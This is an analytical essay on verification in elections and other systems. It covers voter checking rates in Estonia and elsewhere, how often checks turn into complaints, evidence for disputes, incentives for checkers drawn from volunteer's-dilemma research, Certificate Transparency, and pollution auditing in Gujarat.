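Estonian men check their online votes far more often than women do. In 2015, 6.16% of men who voted online checked, compared with 2.64% of women. The gap was about as wide in 2013 and wider in 2014. Malware on a voter's computer could often guess the voter's sex from the name on their ID card. If it altered only women's ballots, it could change 112 before the chance of discovery reached 95%, compared with 69 if it chose voters at random. That difference is modest, but malware might also use clues that predict checking better than sex does.

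### From a look to a complaint

The other assumption, that every check on an altered ballot leads to a complaint, is less accurate. *Election Security is Harder Than You Think* (Bernhard, 2020) describes an experiment with ballot-marking devices, touchscreen machines that print a paper ballot that the voter then scans. Officials can recount the paper later, but a recount can't correct a ballot that the machine printed wrongly and the voter never read.

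Bernhard and his colleagues set up mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, each with three voting devices, a scanner, and a ballot box. They invited library visitors to try out a new kind of election technology, and 241 people voted in 13 contests from the city's recent midterm election. The team had rigged the devices so that every printout was wrong in one randomly chosen contest.

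Without prompting, about 40% of participants looked at their printed ballots. Only 7.8% noted in an exit survey that the ballot had changed, and only 6.6% told a poll worker.

These numbers give an effective checking rate, which is the rate that belongs in the detection formula:

r = (share who check) × (share of those who notice the error) × (share of those who report it)

Of the 40% who looked, 19.5% noticed the change (7.8% of all participants), and about 85% of those reported it (6.6% of all participants). This assumes that everyone who mentioned the change in the survey noticed it while looking at the printout, which may not be true.

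If every voter who looked at their ballot had reported the change, a device that altered ten ballots would have had a 99.4% chance of being exposed. With a reporting rate of 6.6%, the chance is 49.5%. At that rate, a 95% chance of exposure requires 44 altered ballots instead of six, and a 95% chance of at least ten complaints requires about 230.

The formula also shows that most of the protection is lost because people look at the paper without noticing that it is wrong. The number of altered ballots needed for a 95% chance would fall from 44 to 37 if everybody who noticed an error reported it, and to 17 if everybody looked and noticed errors as often as the participants who looked. It would fall to eight if the same 40% looked but all of them noticed.

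The team tried several ways to raise these rates. A sign above the scanner telling voters to verify their ballots had no useful effect. A spoken reminder from a poll worker after the ballot had printed helped, and so did a slate, a written list of the candidates to vote for. Participants who had both did best. The slate probably helped because it is hard to remember 13 choices well enough to spot a wrong one. People with no special instructions spent an average of 50 seconds between printing the ballot and submitting it, compared with 62 seconds for those who received extra instructions but no slate, and 83 seconds for everyone who received extra instructions, with or without a slate.

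A laboratory election may understate how carefully people read a real ballot, because nothing depended on the result. But Ann Arbor's library visitors were well educated and had come to a study of voting technology, so they may have checked more carefully than most voters. A real cheat could also do better than choosing a contest at random, for instance by changing votes for an office that few people follow. Bernhard found that participants who noticed the error were more likely to have voted in every contest. A dishonest machine has a voter's choices before it prints the ballot, so it could alter only the ballots of people who skipped contests.

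### What a successful check can miss

Estonian checkers are probably much more likely to notice a changed vote than the library visitors in Ann Arbor were, because the phone shows one name instead of thirteen and the voter has chosen to check. If Estonians were as inattentive as the library visitors, only about one check in six would lead to a report, and the 10% checking rate of 2024 would fall to an effective rate of 1.7%. A cheat could then alter about 180 ballots, instead of about 30, before facing a 95% chance of discovery. This estimate is best read as a pessimistic limit.

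Checks in Estonia have also failed for innocent reasons, and voters seem to have reported only some of these failures. In 2014, faults in the iPhone version of the checking app made sound ballots look wrong or missing. Heiberg and colleagues found 196 malformed requests from that app in the logs, while the support desk recorded four complaints about an iPhone fault. These counts don't give a reporting rate, because one person may have sent many of the requests and the two counts may not refer to the same fault. They do suggest that some voters who saw a check fail tried again or gave up.

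By 2015, about one checking attempt in ten failed, usually for innocent reasons. Of 965 failures, 615 came from outdated versions of the app, and most of the others came from people who had waited too long or had already used up their three downloads.

Other failures of the check would leave no trace. The phone exposes a compromised computer only if the same attacker doesn't control both. To account for this, Heiberg and Willemson suppose, for illustration, that only half of the checks in 2013 came from independent devices. The effective rate then drops from 3.4% to 1.7%, but an attacker who altered 200 ballots would still have faced a 97% chance of discovery. They add that voters occasionally check with someone else's phone, which an attacker could hardly plan for.

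The designers chose phones for checking partly because phones and computers ran different operating systems, which forced voters to use two devices. The State Electoral Office's *Introduction to i-voting* still describes the check as a separate app on a smart device. Phone voting would weaken this separation, since many people would be tempted to vote and check on the same phone. Estonia's electoral committee had approved phone voting for the 2027 parliamentary election, but the Supreme Court annulled the decision, the public broadcaster ERR reports in *Riigikohus tühistas otsuse korraldada mobiiliga hääletamine*. The court objected that Google's and Apple's app stores would distribute the voting app beyond the reach of Estonian law. It was willing to let the stores distribute the checking app, whose role it considered important but secondary.

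Heiberg and Willemson describe two further attacks in which an attentive voter with an uncompromised phone would see the right name. In one, malware sends a ballot for the wrong candidate but shows the voter the QR code from someone else's genuine ballot for her chosen candidate. Infected computers could share such codes, and because most voters never check, each code would rarely be scanned. The time limit makes this difficult, and the server raises an alarm if phones use one code too often. In the other attack, malware records the PIN of the voter's ID card and casts a new vote the next time she inserts the card, perhaps for a bank transfer. Her check was correct when she made it, but the new vote replaces the one she saw. In 2014 the system could not alert her to this, so the effective rate against such an attack was zero, however many people checked.

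### Why people do not check

A voter who trusts the officials running an election has little reason to test their work. For *Mental Models of Verifiability in Voting* (2013), Olembo, Bartsch and Volkamer asked people in Germany how a vote could be verified. Some described verification as trust in the people and institutions involved, which required no action from the voter. Others had no idea what verifying a vote could mean. Neither group is likely to open a second app after voting. Paper elections have taught people that their part ends at the ballot box, so voters need to be told why a new system requires another step.

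Even people who want to check may find it too hard. When Acemyan, Kortum and colleagues (2014) had people try the verifiable systems Helios, Scantegrity and Prêt à Voter, little more than half of the attempts to cast a ballot succeeded, and the success rate for checking was even lower. The Estonian check is much easier for voters, which may be one reason its use has grown. But even with an easier tool, a voter who has never seen a vote go wrong learns nothing new from a successful check, so she has less reason to do it again.

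People may also check without reading carefully. In Ann Arbor, about four in five of those who looked at the printout missed the error. Most of them presumably thought they had done what the machine asked, but they had only confirmed that a ballot came out. This explains why a general reminder on a sign did so little, while a slate, which voters can compare with the printout line by line, did much more. It also means that officials who want to raise the effective rate can't rely on counts of lookups or app downloads, since a campaign may bring in people who check without really reading.

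The Estonian logs don't show why people check. The Victorian survey found no sign that people checked because they were worried about electronic voting. If curiosity about the technology matters more, the checking rate is a poor measure of public suspicion, and a rise from 4% to 10% needn't mean that people have become more worried or more confident.

### Wide margins and close ones

RIA takes the record rate of 2024 as evidence that the system is reliable, and argues that more checks make the organisers more certain that neither the system nor voters' devices have been compromised. For a large fraud, this argument holds even at the older, lower rates. Suppose an attacker had tried to switch 1% of Estonia's online votes in 2015, about 1,760 ballots. At a rate of 4.3%, voters would have checked about 75 of them. Even if only one in six of those checks had led to a complaint, the authorities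 could have expected about 12 complaints, and the chance of receiving none would have been about four in a million.

The same rates give little protection to a small council. Suppose an attacker knows that the last seat depends on five votes. If voters check 3.43% of the ballots, the chance that they check at least one of those five is 16%, and at 10% it is 41%. Even Victoria's 13.4% would catch such a fraud only about half the time. National checking rates obscure this risk because an attacker targeting one council has to evade only the checks on that council's ballots. Estonia's 3.43% rate in 2013 came from local elections, where contests of this size are common.

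If voters check a random 4% of the ballots in a two-candidate contest, they have a 95% chance of catching a stolen result when the announced lead is at least 150 votes. If they check 10%, a lead of about 60 is enough. If the authorities won't act on fewer than ten complaints, the lead has to be about 780 votes at the 4% rate and 310 at the 10% rate. If one complaint is enough but only one check in six leads to a report, the lead has to be at least 900 at the 4% rate. Most national contests are decided by far more than 900 votes, but many local ones are decided by fewer than 60.

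Bernhard modelled a large, close election with a margin of 0.5%, in which everybody votes on ballot-marking devices. With 100,000 voters the lead is 500 votes, so a cheat has to change about 250. If 6.6% of affected voters report the change and get a corrected ballot, the machines have to alter about 268 ballots, which produces about 18 complaints. Under the detection formula, discovery is nearly certain, since the chance of no complaint at all is about one in a hundred million. But only about one voter in 5,600 would be complaining about an altered ballot, and some voters at machines that work correctly will also complain because they pressed the wrong name. Bernhard concludes that the devices are safe for general use only if voters become dramatically better at verifying their ballots or if officials treat a very small number of complaints as a sign of attack.

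The problem becomes easier if only the voters who need the machines use them, for example because they can't mark paper by hand. If 5% of voters use the machines and the rest fill in ballots with a pen, the cheat still has to alter about 268 ballots, but now out of 5,000. The 18 complaints then amount to one for every 280 machine users. Officials would have a much better chance of recognising that something was wrong, even though voters are no more careful than before.

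## What one failed check can prove to others

Suppose Alice votes for Baker on her phone, checks her ballot and finds a vote for Clark. She calls the election office. The official has to consider that the system may have changed her vote, but also that she may have tapped the wrong name, misremembered her choice, or lied because she supports the losing party. The ballot is secret, so he can't look up what she chose. He has only her word unless the check leaves transferable evidence, meaning proof that convinces people who didn't make the check.

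In *Dispute Resolution in Voting*, Basin, Radomirović and Schmid (2020) require protection for both the voter and the election authority. An honest voter who finds a fault must be able to convince outsiders that the authority broke the rules, whether through fraud or by mistake. If the authority followed the rules, nobody should be able to convince outsiders that it didn't. Accepting every complaint would expose honest officials to false accusations, and rejecting every complaint would leave honest voters unprotected. The voter must also have her evidence by the end of the election, a property they call timeliness.

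### Counting complaints

Without better evidence, officials can still count complaints. Suppose that in an election with 100,000 voters, 4,000 check their ballots and 0.5% of those checkers complain by mistake. Officials should then expect 20 complaints even if the system works perfectly. If a cheat has altered 1,000 votes at random, checkers will find about 40 of them, for a total of about 60 complaints. If he has altered 100, they will find only about four, for a total of about 24.

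Mistakes alone produce 20 complaints on average, and 32 or more in slightly under one election in 100. Suppose the officials investigate only when they receive at least 32.

| Altered votes | Expected complaints | Chance that checkers find at least one altered vote | Chance of 32 or more complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | none to find | 0.8% |
| 100 | 24 | 98% | 7% |
| 250 | 30 | over 99.9% | 38% |
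| 500 | 40 | over 99.9% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 60 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the cheat alters 100 votes, somebody will almost certainly see an altered ballot, but officials will almost certainly not investigate. He can alter about 550 votes before the chance of an investigation reaches 95%. If every checker could prove her complaint, the chance would reach 95% at 74 altered votes.

Adding checkers helps less than the detection formula suggests, because more checkers also make more mistakes. If 16,000 people check, officials should expect 80 false complaints, and the smallest fraud they can detect with 95% confidence falls only from about 550 votes to about 250.

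The officials also need to know the 0.5% error rate beforehand, and a new system has no earlier elections from which to estimate it. If 1.5% of people made mistakes, 60 complaints from 4,000 checkers would be normal. Forty supporters of the loser who agreed to lie would produce as many complaints as a fraud of 1,000 votes. And if only one check in six leads to a complaint, as in the library experiment with ballot-marking devices, a fraud of that size adds about seven complaints instead of 40, which is too few to distinguish from chance variation.

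### iVote in New South Wales

New South Wales used iVote, an online voting system without transferable evidence, in its 2015 state election. Halderman and Teague examined the public parts of the system while voting was under way and described the results in *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015). The voting page loaded a program for visitor statistics from an outside company's server, whose security settings scored an F in a standard test. An attacker who could intercept a voter's connection, for example through an insecure wireless network, could break the server's weakest encryption for about $100 and replace the program with one that changed the vote before the page encrypted it. Halderman and Teague showed that the attack worked on the electoral commission's practice site.

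The electoral commission removed the statistics program the day after the problem was reported, but about 66,000 people had already voted. The last seat in the upper house was decided by 3,177 votes. Nobody knows whether anyone used the weakness.

Computerworld's *NSW Electoral Commission defends iVote system* reported the commission's reply that the claims were overstated. *If it weren't for those meddling cryptographers!*, a critical blog post by Juvonen, quotes the commission's argument that in a real attack the verification service would have alerted voters, who would have contacted the commission. Its evidence was that none of the 1.7% of users who had phoned the service had found an anomaly.

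The system took 283,669 votes, so that percentage represents about 4,800 people. If an attacker had altered 3,177 votes at random, about 54 of these people would have called about an altered one. The argument would therefore have been strong if the service had worked as intended and every fault had led to a complaint. But 10% of attempts retrieved no vote, which is roughly 480 failures if each person tried once. Vanessa Teague told a parliamentary committee in 2016 that the commission had left out these callers and still had not published their number, according to Computerworld's *NSW's eVoting system under fire*. She also pointed to a review by the consultants PwC, which listed a repair to a file that had been "preventing verification".

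A caller who found no vote might have written down the wrong number, or the system might have lost her vote. If someone had deleted 3,177 votes, about 54 of the 480 failures would have come from those voters, and nothing in the system would have distinguished them from the other 426. The commission could not compare the number of failures with earlier elections, because it had introduced the verification service for that one.

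Halderman and Teague had warned about this gap. The iVote design gave officials no evidence for or against a complaint, so they would have struggled to tell an attack from voter error. An attacker could also keep complaints low with a version of the clash attack. He could intercept a voter's registration and give her the login details of a like-minded person who had already voted. She would phone the service and hear the vote she expected, while he used her real registration to cast his own vote. Like-minded voters are easy to find because many Australians copy the ranking on their party's printed card (about 40% do so exactly in neighbouring Victoria). Some guesses would be wrong and produce complaints, but far fewer than the stolen votes, and Halderman and Teague feared that a court might uphold a false result because there were so few complaints.

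The commission later ordered a review from Roger Wilkins, published as the NSW Electoral Commission's *Report on security of the iVote system*. Wilkins advised the commission to collect evidence that would satisfy a judge, since a court makes the final decision on a disputed election. He noted that the deadlines for going to court are very short. The failure rate came out far too late for a candidate to rely on it. Wilkins recommended that the commission publish the number of verified votes and the verification results after every election.

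He also suggested making verification compulsory. Members of his expert panel objected that people would misremember their preferences and report errors that had not happened. At the 0.5% mistake rate used above, there would have been about 1,400 false complaints if everyone had checked in 2015. Wilkins answered that verification is also about each voter's own trust, and that voters would know the system worked because they had checked it. This may be true for voters whose checks succeed, but officials still could not settle the complaints of the rest.

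### Contestable and defensible systems

Halderman and Teague conclude that there is neither evidence that anyone exploited the weaknesses nor adequate proof that nobody did. *Ballot-Marking Devices Cannot Ensure the Will of the Voters* (2020), by Andrew Appel, Richard DeMillo and Philip Stark, defines two properties that would have supplied such evidence. A voting system is contestable if, whenever a software error changes the outcome, somebody can produce public evidence that the outcome is untrustworthy. It is defensible if, whenever the outcome is correct, officials can produce convincing public evidence that it is, even if some equipment malfunctioned.

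Appel, DeMillo and Stark apply this test to ballot-marking devices. A voter who notices a wrong name on the printout can ask for a fresh ballot, which corrects her own vote, but she can't show an official that the machine made the error, so officials can't tell a hacked machine from a careless voter. Even if they believed every complaint, they would have no correct record to show who really won, and they might have to hold a new election. If the machines worked perfectly, the officials could not prove that either. The researchers conclude that the system is neither contestable nor defensible, and they recommend that most voters mark paper by hand.

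A voter can make a mistake with a pen too, but no software marks the paper for her, so a recount can correct a wrong machine count. This also requires the paper to survive intact. Bernhard and colleagues point out that a risk-limiting audit confirms what the paper shows but cannot detect that someone replaced it, so officials first have to check how they stored and tracked the ballots.

A large number of complaints can also be public evidence. In the example above, 60 complaints would have been good grounds for an investigation if the officials knew the normal rate. But the count doesn't show which votes were wrong, and a losing party can inflate it. It might persuade a court to look into a large fraud, but it can't settle a close race, where a few dozen altered votes are enough to change the result.

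### Receipts that the server signs

Designers can give voters much better evidence when a ballot goes missing after it is sent. Suppose Alice's phone sends her encrypted ballot and the election server replies with a digitally signed receipt. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can test with a matching public key. If Alice's ballot is missing from the public record after the polls close, she publishes the receipt, which doesn't reveal her vote. Anyone can test the signature, so officials can't deny that the server received the ballot. Alice can't forge a receipt for a ballot she never sent, so officials are also protected from false accusations.

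With signed receipts, officials no longer need to know how often people make mistakes, because a mistaken voter has no valid receipt to show. But the proof depends on the signing key staying secret. Anyone who steals the key can forge receipts for ballots that never existed and make an honest server appear to have cheated.

When voters use paper, short codes like those hidden in Takoma Park's ballots can replace signatures. Benaloh and colleagues note that a voter who falsely accuses the system then has to guess a correct code. Suppose each code has three digits and the ballot lists five candidates. A voter who falsely claims to have seen a different code from the one on the website has to name one of the four other codes on her ballot, out of 999 possibilities, so about one false claim in 250 succeeds. One complaint with a correct code is therefore strong evidence, and two are close to proof.

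Signed receipts fail if the server takes the ballot and never replies, because Alice then has no receipt and the server can claim that nothing arrived. Basin and colleagues studied which arrangements of voters, devices and communication channels can guarantee her evidence by the end of the election, and found that all of them need strong assumptions. For example, the network must not lose certain messages, or some party must always answer any correct message it receives, even if it is dishonest in other ways. In practice, a voter who gets no receipt needs time to vote another way, such as at a polling station, so it is better not to send a ballot at the last minute.

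A person who didn't vote needs protection too, since someone could add a ballot in her name. She has no receipt to show and can't prove that she didn't vote. Where each voter can cast only one ballot, Basin and colleagues prove that she is protected if everyone can check that each recorded ballot came from a different voter.

Small groups can settle some disputes by giving up a little secrecy. *Phrase-Verified Voting* (2021) describes a scheme for remote votes in groups such as a university department. The organisers send everyone a list that pairs each voter's secret phrase with a vote. If Alice finds the wrong vote beside her phrase, she tells a panel her name, her phrase and her vote. The panel announces the disputed entry without naming her, and the organisers correct the list. But if her phrase is missing, the panel can't tell whether the organisers lost her vote or she is lying. No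 voter needed the panel in the elections that used the scheme.

Even conclusive proof of a missing ballot does not prove that the wrong candidate won. If 4% of voters check at random and one of them proves that her ballot is missing, the best guess is that about 25 ballots are missing, and more than about 120 would be surprising. A lead of 2,000 votes would survive a loss of that size. Bernhard and colleagues argue that officials can tolerate a level of detected errors that would be very unlikely if the outcome were wrong, because nobody wants to repeat an election every time a check fails. Similarly, New South Wales's Court of Disputed Returns generally considers only disputes that could change the result, according to the NSW Electoral Commission's report. One proven failure should therefore start an investigation to establish how far the problem went.

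### Fraud proofs

On some blockchains, a single checker can overturn a wrong result. A blockchain is a public record that many computers keep jointly, so that no single operator can rewrite it. Repeating every calculation on all of them would take a lot of computation, so some systems let one operator process a batch of transactions elsewhere and post the result with the data behind it. The result stands unless somebody successfully challenges it within a fixed period, often about a week. Engineers call a successful challenge a fraud proof.

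Suppose the operator's calculation has a trillion steps, and Carol repeats it on her own computer and gets a different result. The operator must state his intermediate result at the halfway point. If Carol agrees with it, the error must be in the second half, and if she disagrees, it must be in the first. They keep halving the disputed part until, after 40 rounds, they are left with a single step. They agree on its starting point but disagree on its result. The blockchain's computers carry out that step and reject the claim of whoever was wrong.

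Nobody has to trust Carol or know how often challengers make mistakes, because a mistaken or malicious challenger loses at the last step of the dispute. Ten thousand people who never checked are as safe as she is, as long as the network lets her submit a challenge and the software that runs the dispute has no faults.

The operator can still cheat by posting a result and withholding the data. Carol then can't repeat the calculation, so she has no step to dispute. She also can't prove that he withheld anything, because he can release the data as soon as she complains and claim that they were available all along. A server that never sends Alice her receipt creates the same problem, since an outsider who arrives later can't tell who failed to send what. Blockchains therefore need a separate way to ensure that the data are public before they accept a result. Carol's challenge must also reach the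 record before the deadline, so an attacker who can block her messages until then wins without answering her.

### When one honest checker is enough

One honest checker can protect everyone if other people can recheck the disputed fact from public data, or if the accused party has signed a statement that contradicts its own record. The checker must also get the evidence in time and be able to present it to someone who is obliged to act on it. Other people can confirm that an election total is false by rerunning the check on its zero-knowledge proof and seeing it fail. If a ballot is missing from the record, a voter who holds a signed receipt can show the contradiction.

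A phone that encrypts the wrong name meets neither condition. Alice can make it open a test ballot, and the phone can sign that ballot, but the signature shows only that the ballot contains Clark's name. Only Alice knows that she chose Baker. Bernhard and colleagues list as an open problem whether a voting system can supply independently verifiable evidence of such an error. For this step, the public depends on many checkers, a known rate of honest mistakes, and officials who will act on the number of complaints even though nobody can prove the individual complaints.

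## Why checking is left undone, and what pays for it

When one honest checker can protect everybody, each person has a reason to leave the work to someone else. Millions of people may be free to check the proof of an election total, but if they all expect somebody else to do it, perhaps nobody will.

Diekmann (1985) described this situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Each of n people gains b if at least one of them checks, and anyone who checks loses c, which is less than b. Each person would rather check than have nobody do it, but would most like someone else to do it. Everyone decides at the same time, without talking to the others.

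The game has equilibria in which one person checks and the rest do nothing, but strangers have no way of agreeing on who that person should be. If they are all alike, the remaining equilibrium is one in which everybody checks with the same probability p, and it holds only if Alice does equally well by checking and by not checking. If she checks, she gets b − c for certain. If she doesn't, she gets b unless the other n − 1 people all fail to check too, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(n−1). The two choices are equally good when

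(1 − p)^(n−1) = c/b

Each person therefore fails to check with probability (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), and the chance that nobody checks is

(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

| People who could check | Chance that each one checks, c/b = 0.1 | Expected number of checkers, c/b = 0.1 | Chance that nobody checks, c/b = 0.1 | Chance that nobody checks, c/b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 68% | 2.1 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
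| 10 | 23% | 2.3 | 7.7% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 2.3 | 9.8% | 0.95% |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 2.3 | 10.0% | 1.0% |

If the benefit is ten times the cost, the chance that nobody checks is 1% in a group of two, 7.7% in a group of ten, and almost 10% in a very large group. Alice's expected gain in this equilibrium is b − c whatever the group's size, the same as if she always checked herself. A tool that cuts the cost to a hundredth of the benefit lowers the chance that nobody in a very large group checks to about 1%.

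### Large groups in practice

Experiments support only half of this theory. Goeree, Holt and Smith's *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (2017) found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as Diekmann's equilibrium predicts. But larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer, and the equilibrium predicts the opposite. Campos-Mercade's *The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect* found the same pattern when someone needed help. Each bystander in a larger group helped later and less often, yet the person in need got help sooner and more often. According to a summary of the research in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments typically confirm that individuals volunteer less often in larger groups, but not that the chance of somebody volunteering falls.

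Some people volunteer because they want to be the one who acts. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave $10 to everybody in a group except one unlucky member. Anyone else could give up $1 or $4 to share the loss, and only the first volunteer paid. Between 15% and 36% of participants volunteered at the first instant. The share was highest when helping cost $1 and the organisers announced the helper's name. If 15% of people behave like this, the chance that a random group of 30 contains none of them is less than 1%, and it keeps falling as the group grows.

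The most favourable evidence comes from a real workplace. For *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) hired more than 2,000 people online to rate user comments for hate speech. They then asked for one volunteer per team to rate another 30 comments, and promised every team member a bonus of €0.90 if anyone agreed. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members, so in the largest teams about 150 people offered to do a job that needed one. Team size did matter when the researchers told workers that the extra ratings served no purpose beyond the bonus. Workers who thought a teammate would volunteer were more likely to volunteer, so news that other people check may encourage checking.

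These findings are good news for universal verification, where a single checker is enough. They help less with individual verification, which needs many voters to check their own ballots, because Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that the eager minority can't solve problems that require widespread participation. The experiments also used tasks that took seconds or minutes and needed no special skill. If 2,000 people in a country were able to verify an election proof properly, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing it, there would be a 14% chance that nobody did.

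Groups do better when one member can act more cheaply than the rest. In *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018) had 252 students play a game in which a thief could take 50 units of money from each victim, and any victim could pay to get it all back for everyone. When this cost every victim 25, each paid less often in groups of five than in pairs. When it cost one victim 25 and the others 35, the groups came to rely on the one with the lower cost. That victim at first paid less often in the larger groups, but after some rounds paid as often as in pairs.

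### Checks that almost never find anything

In those experiments everyone knew that something was wrong. A checker usually expects to find nothing wrong, so the expected benefit of checking is smaller. If Alice would pay $500 to expose a stolen election but thinks the chance of theft is 1%, a check is worth $5 to her. If it takes an evening, she would skip it even if no one else could do it.

On some blockchains, miners, who run the computers that keep the record, compete to add the next block of transactions and earn a reward. Each miner should first check the blocks that others have added, but nobody pays for that work, and it takes time away from competing. Rational miners therefore accept blocks without checking them. *Demystifying incentives in the consensus computer* (Luu, Teutsch and colleagues, 2015) named this problem the verifier's dilemma. On 4 July 2015, miners who had skipped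 these checks caused a temporary split in the Bitcoin network.

*How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) proposes rewarding checkers for reporting errors, penalizing them for false alarms, and using the blockchain to settle each dispute. But checkers can earn the reward only if there are errors to find. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proves that no payment scheme based only on reports of "success" or "fail" has a stable outcome in which operators never cheat and checkers always check. If operators never cheat, the right report is always "success", so checkers can send it without doing the work, and operators can then cheat without being caught.

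Suppose a check costs $1 and a checker who finds a real error earns a $1,000 bounty. Checking pays only if more than one result in a thousand is false. If cheating becomes rarer than that, checkers stop, and cheating becomes attractive again. Raising the bounty to $10,000 lowers the threshold to one in ten thousand, but no bounty brings it to zero.

The remedy is to secretly plant false results among the real ones and pay checkers for finding them, so that there is always something to find, even when every operator is honest. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) showed in simulations of the Ethereum blockchain that deliberately inserting invalid blocks reduced the problem. The dilemma's effect on Ethereum was small at the time, though the researchers expected it to grow with block size.

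If one result in 50 is a planted error and a check costs $1, a bounty of a little over $50 for each planted error found makes checking worthwhile. Alternatively, the organiser can pay a flat fee of just over $1 per report and fine checkers more than $50 whenever they approve a planted error. Both schemes make it hard for a checker to collect the money without doing the work, but the organiser still spends at least $1 per check on average.

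Planted errors also measure how good the checkers are. If checkers find 40 of 50 planted errors, they probably catch about 80% of similar real errors, which makes a report that they found nothing else much more informative. Bernhard's rigged voting machines in Ann Arbor served this purpose, since he knew which printouts were wrong and could count how many voters noticed.

Planted errors need to be hard to recognise, because checkers who can recognise them will look for nothing else. A dishonest operator might also claim that a genuine error was planted. To prevent this, the organiser can publish a hash of the list of planted errors beforehand, which fixes the list without revealing it, and release the list afterwards. Any error not on the list is genuine. Election officials can't tamper with real votes as a test, but they could publish data from a mock election that includes a faulty proof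 and see who notices.

In *It Takes Two*, Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) propose a way to pay checkers when nobody knows the right answer, by comparing their reports with one another. They prove that honest checking is then each checker's best strategy, even if the checks sometimes give wrong answers. Like most of the proposals for blockchains, their scheme assumes that checkers respond to payment as the theory expects.

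### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Certificate Transparency, which helps protect the identity of websites, shows what can happen when records are public and checking is left to whoever is interested. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate, which is a statement that a particular key belongs to that web address, signed by a company or public body called a certification authority. A device accepts certificates from every authority on its list, so one careless authority can put any website at risk.

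In 2011 hackers broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. Engineers responded by creating public logs of certificates. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with proof that at least two logs have recorded it. The logs don't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, but the owner of a web address can search them and report any certificate she didn't order. Anyone else can read the logs too, but only she knows for certain which certificates she ordered.

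The internet company Cloudflare runs a service at 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to turn website names into numerical addresses. An attacker with a false certificate for 1.1.1.1 could pose as the service if he could also intercept a victim's traffic and the victim's device trusted the authority that signed the certificate. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian certification authority, issued twelve such certificates without permission between 18 February 2024 and 26 August 2025. Fina said it had entered the wrong address during internal tests.

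The first public report, a post on the website Hacker News, appeared on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after Fina issued the first certificate. Fina had revoked five of the twelve certificates within about half an hour of issuing them and four others after 19 to 42 days. The remaining three were still valid, and the oldest was 99 days old.

Cloudflare didn't react to the Hacker News post. On 2 September someone reported the problem through its programme for security researchers, but staff misjudged that report and another early the next day. Later that morning a message on a public mailing list reached the right team, which replied 34 minutes later. CyberInsider's *Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 DNS privacy risked by unauthorized certificates* names the sender as the security researcher Youfu Zhang and calls his message the first public report, though Cloudflare's timeline puts the Hacker News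 post two days earlier. Fina had revoked all the remaining certificates by the following morning.

Cloudflare was the checker best placed to catch this. It owned the service, operated some of the logs and ran a monitor that warned customers about wrongly issued certificates for their own addresses. Everyone else could sensibly have left the job to Cloudflare, by the logic of the unequal groups in Przepiorka and Diekmann's experiment. But its monitoring system didn't send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses such as 1.1.1.1. Even if it had, staff couldn't have reviewed every alert by hand, because Cloudflare had too many certificates and lacked good enough filters. It also hadn't switched on alerts for all its domains, because the alerts were so noisy.

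The second and third failures resemble the verifier's dilemma inside a single company. Nearly every alert concerned a certificate that Cloudflare had ordered itself, so reading the alerts took time and almost never revealed a problem. Cloudflare had a strong interest in finding a false certificate and the means to do it, but had not done enough to make each check quick. It promised better filters and alerts, and later that month added a public dashboard for exploring the logs.

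The fact that outsiders noticed supports the case that a few checkers are enough. One person's message was sufficient, because a certificate carries its issuer's signature, so anybody can see who made it. But the evidence had been available for more than 18 months, which would have been far too long in a real attack. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates, though it could not confirm Fina's statement that it had destroyed the private keys.

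Cloudflare also calls the detection "a lucky one". Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most programs that use the 1.1.1.1 service don't. Fina could have issued the same certificates without logging them, and some of those programs would still have accepted them. No search of the logs would then have found the certificates.

### Who pays the checker

Paying somebody to check removes the temptation to leave it to others, but the payer may not want an honest answer. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories must submit a yearly environmental audit. The factories chose and paid their auditors. The rules were strict on paper. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off any auditor who filed false reports.

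The audit reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 at the textile plants that made up most of the sample, so many auditors presumably skipped some measurements. An auditor known for being lenient could also expect more customers.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report on a two-year experiment with 473 factories, about half of which they moved at random to a new system. It made four changes:

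- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements on unannounced visits.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

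The repeat visits work like planted errors. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal to randomly change the thing being inspected and see whether the inspector reports the change. Pollution varies by itself, so measuring it again also tests whether the inspector reports changes. If an auditor invented the results of ten visits and 20% of visits were re-checked, the detection formula gives an 89% chance that a college would repeat at least one of the ten. A single mismatch proved little, because a typical repeat came ten days later and the factory's emissions might have changed. The pay formula therefore averaged the differences over nine pollutants.

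Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges repeat measurements at a sample of factories in the old system, without warning the auditors. The results therefore compare two groups of factories at the same time, rather than the same factories before and after the reform.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per audit, in rupees | about 24,000 | 45,000 on average |
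| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
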